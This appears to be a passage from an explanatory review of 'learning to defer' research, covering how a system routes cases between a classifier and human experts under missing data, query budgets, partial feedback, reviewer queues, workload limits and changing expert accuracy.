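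If ten workers with an average accuracy of 77% made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. It was actually right 87% of the time, probably because many workers misread the same posts or because some of the "correct" labels were wrong.

When the system drew a smaller committee at random according to the workers' weights, it needed about 60 members to match the classifier. Asking 60 people about one post would defeat the purpose of deferral. Keswani and colleagues attribute the result to the short records, which make it hard to tell good workers from bad ones. Gaps in the data may also have contributed, because only about ten of the 170 workers had labelled each post. With roughly equal weights, a draw of 60 would include three or four of those ten, and a draw of five would usually include none.

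### Filling in missing answers

Many training methods need every expert's answer to every past case. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, generate most of these answers from a few real ones:

1. They train an image model on the true labels of all the cases, so that it learns which features matter for the task.
2. They use the expert's few real answers to train a second model, which predicts from those features whether the expert would be right. This model also learns from images the expert never saw. When it is confident about an image, training pushes it to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy.
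3. Where the second model predicts a correct answer, they fill in the true label. Elsewhere they fill in a wrong label at random.

Three deferral algorithms tested on chest X-rays with 12 real answers from one radiologist reached about 99% of the accuracy they had with the radiologist's full record. For example, if the full record gave 90% accuracy, the 12 answers would give about 89%.

Generating extra answers from an expert's few real ones works only if the expert's mistakes follow patterns that can be learned from the features. If a radiologist is 80% accurate, an accuracy estimate based on a dozen real answers has a standard error of about 12 points, and thousands of answers generated from them can do little to reduce it. Hemmer and colleagues found no systematic increase in unequal treatment of patient groups, though differences in accuracy between age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 points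 across the three algorithms.

When a system has several experts, it can use some experts' records to help fill gaps in others. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains one shared model to predict when each expert will be right, with a short numerical profile for each expert. What the model learns from experts with many recorded answers can then help it predict when experts with few will be right.

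Nguyen and colleagues estimate the missing answers repeatedly during training. If Ben never labelled a certain joke, their method estimates what he would have said and which member of the team was the best choice for it. It then retrains the router, the classifier and a model of each expert on these estimates, and repeats both steps. Later rounds can revise an early wrong guess, which isn't possible when a separate model fills in the answers beforehand.

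They tested this by deleting answers at random. The table gives accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the classifier and the experts. "Filled in first" is the better of two methods that complete the records before training the router, as Hemmer and colleagues' method does.

| Task | No answers missing | 70% missing: gaps skipped | 70% missing: filled in first | 70% missing: Nguyen and colleagues |
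|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, two simulated experts | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Colon tissue, two pathologists | 89.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone, eight annotators | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The new method lost the least accuracy on the first two tasks. On the photographs, filling in the missing answers first worked less well than skipping them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to simulated mistakes that followed no pattern among similar images. On mouse bone, every method did better with most of the answers missing. With complete records, the simplest system favoured the annotator whose accuracy fell to 84.5% on the test images, but with 70% of the answers missing, it happened to favour one who scored 85.3%.

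Deleting records at random distorts experts' measured accuracy less than most real gaps do. If a platform sends its hardest posts to its best moderators, their records will look worse than those of colleagues who see only easy posts. A model can correct for this only if its input features show which posts are hard.

### Paying for fewer answers

A platform can also choose which answers to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true labels are known and that each expert's answer costs money. For each post, its method picks one expert at random and then decides whether to ask them. It keeps a set of routing rules that fit the data so far, and usually asks if those rules disagree about the expert's score on the post. If the scores are similar, it usually doesn't ask, because the answer would do little to help choose among the rules.

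The system weights each answer by the inverse of the chance of collecting it, to avoid distorting the averages. If it picks one of three experts at random and then has a 50% chance of asking that expert, the chance of collecting the answer is one in six, so the answer counts six times.

When a nearly perfect routing rule exists, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of posts, so a hundred times as many posts require about ten times as many answers. This guarantee assumes that at least one expert is right on every post. The assumption fails if, for example, every moderator mistakes a greeting for an insult.

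In their tests, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the queries. Part of the saving comes from asking at most one expert per post. With three experts, this takes at most a third as many answers as asking all of them about every post.

### Feedback from the chosen expert only

Once a system is in use, it may learn only whether the decision-maker it chose was right. If it misjudged the accuracy of one it doesn't choose, that early mistake can last indefinitely.

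Suppose Ben judges 85% of dialect jokes correctly and Ana 75%. The system gives each of them four jokes, then sends each later joke to whoever has the better record at that point. There is an 11% chance that Ben gets at least two of his four wrong. If he does and Ana gets three right, the system sends her the next joke and almost certainly all the later ones. Her record settles near 75%, while Ben's stays at 50% or below because the system doesn't ask him again. The platform's accuracy on these posts is then 10 percentage points lower than if Ben judged them, and more data doesn't help because it is all about Ana.

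Overrating an expert is less harmful than underrating one, because the system keeps asking that person and records their mistakes. One remedy is to rank experts by a generous estimate of their accuracy that moves towards their actual record as answers accumulate. This gives experts with short records another chance. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses several such methods for comparison, including one that keeps a separate model of each expert and chooses only among those available.

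The cautious estimate that Saketos and colleagues use works for the same reason. When it underrates the language model, the system collects more reviews, which correct the estimate. A version that used the plain average sometimes relied on the model too early and stopped collecting those reviews.

Dang and colleagues instead make some choices at random. In their theoretical analysis, the share of random choices after the first few cases is one divided by the cube root of the case number: 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. If the system can choose between two labels and three moderators, each of these five options gets a fifth of the random choices. At the thousandth post, the system therefore has a 2% chance of giving the wrong label to gather information. That may be tolerable for spam but not for medical diagnosis, where a hospital would have to limit random choices to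 qualified people.

The method also allows for absent experts. It ignores them when choosing and leaves their scores unchanged, so a moderator who returns from leave starts with the old score. In a test on 100,000 news articles in four categories, three simulated experts each initially knew two categories and guessed on the others. Both their knowledge and their availability changed over time. The system mostly chose experts who were right, and its overall accuracy rose.

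The guarantee is weaker than this result might suggest, because it compares the system only with the best single rule for the whole period. If two experts swap specialities halfway through and the features don't include the date, every fixed rule is wrong about them half the time, so a system can match the best rule and still be wrong about them just as often.

### Queues and overload

Reviews also take time. In the main tests of Saketos and colleagues, the system is penalized 1 for a mistake, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. If reviewers handled every case immediately, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%, because the expected penalty for a mistake then exceeds 0.25. But reviewers finish a case in only 35% of rounds. The expected wait raises the penalty for a review to about 0.31, so even with an empty queue, the system should defer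 only when accuracy is below about 69%. The threshold falls further as the queue grows.

That model treats the reviewers as interchangeable. When experts differ, a router that ranks them correctly can send most of the work to the best one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is unfair to radiologists on fixed salaries, because the most accurate get more work for the same pay. The extra work can also cause mistakes. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

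One remedy is dropout, in which Keswani and colleagues leave out votes at random during training. When the best moderator's vote is missing, the committee's prediction tends to be further from the truth, so the update gives more weight to others who are right. In their simulations, leaving out about a fifth of the votes reduced the load on the best experts without lowering accuracy. Much higher rates prevented the system from learning who was accurate. Dropout doesn't cap anyone's workload, so a small group can still end up with most of the cases. The researchers didn't use it with the real crowdworkers, whose records already had many gaps.

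Another option is to penalize deferring to busy experts more heavily, but the right penalty can be hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues tried a related penalty to make the classifier handle 20% of cases. With a penalty weight of 1 the classifier handled none, with a weight of 50 it handled all of them, and searching for a weight in between didn't produce a stable result.

The method therefore limits each member's share of the work. During training, it multiplies each expert's chance of getting a case by that expert's own factor, which is the same for every case, and adjusts the factors until the shares fall within the limits. Suppose Ana's factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 1. A case that favoured Ana by 60 to 40 now favours Ben by 40 to 30, but one that favoured her by 90 to 10 still goes to her, so she keeps the cases where her advantage is greatest.

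The table shows the effect with three pathologists and a classifier on colon tissue. The percentages in the column headings are each member's own accuracy.

| Limits | Pathologist 1 (91%) | Pathologist 2 (87%) | Pathologist 3 (99%) | Classifier (82%) | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the pathologists | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| Equal shares | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

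Equal shares lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points, assuming the third pathologist stays just as accurate with nearly twice the work. If the extra load lowered that person's accuracy by more than 2.3 points, equal shares would be more accurate. On mouse bone, equal shares were more accurate even without fatigue, because they stopped the system from relying on the annotator with the best training record.

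Saketos and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Alves and others that assigns cases within each expert's own workload limit, using error rates estimated beforehand.

### Experts who change

An old record can hide a recent decline. Suppose Ben was right on 850 of his first 1,000 dialect jokes, but new slang has since lowered his accuracy to 70%. Carla is right on 80%. A system that averages Ben's whole record will keep preferring him for another 500 jokes, and he will make about 50 more mistakes on them than Carla would.

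If the system counted only Ben's latest 200 answers, it would detect a change in his accuracy sooner, but its estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points. Shorter windows detect changes faster but produce more false alarms. Some methods tested in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* keep accumulating data until a detector signals a change, then start again. Nguyen and colleagues suggest live tracking of accuracy for fast changes such as fatigue, and gradual updates for slow ones such as improvement with practice.

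Staff turnover is a more abrupt change, since a new moderator has no record. Keswani and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into areas of expertise and training the system on experts who each represent one area. A platform could then assign a newcomer to the closest area without retraining the whole system. The platform would still need some of the newcomer's answers to choose the area, and an accuracy of 77% measured on 20 answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.
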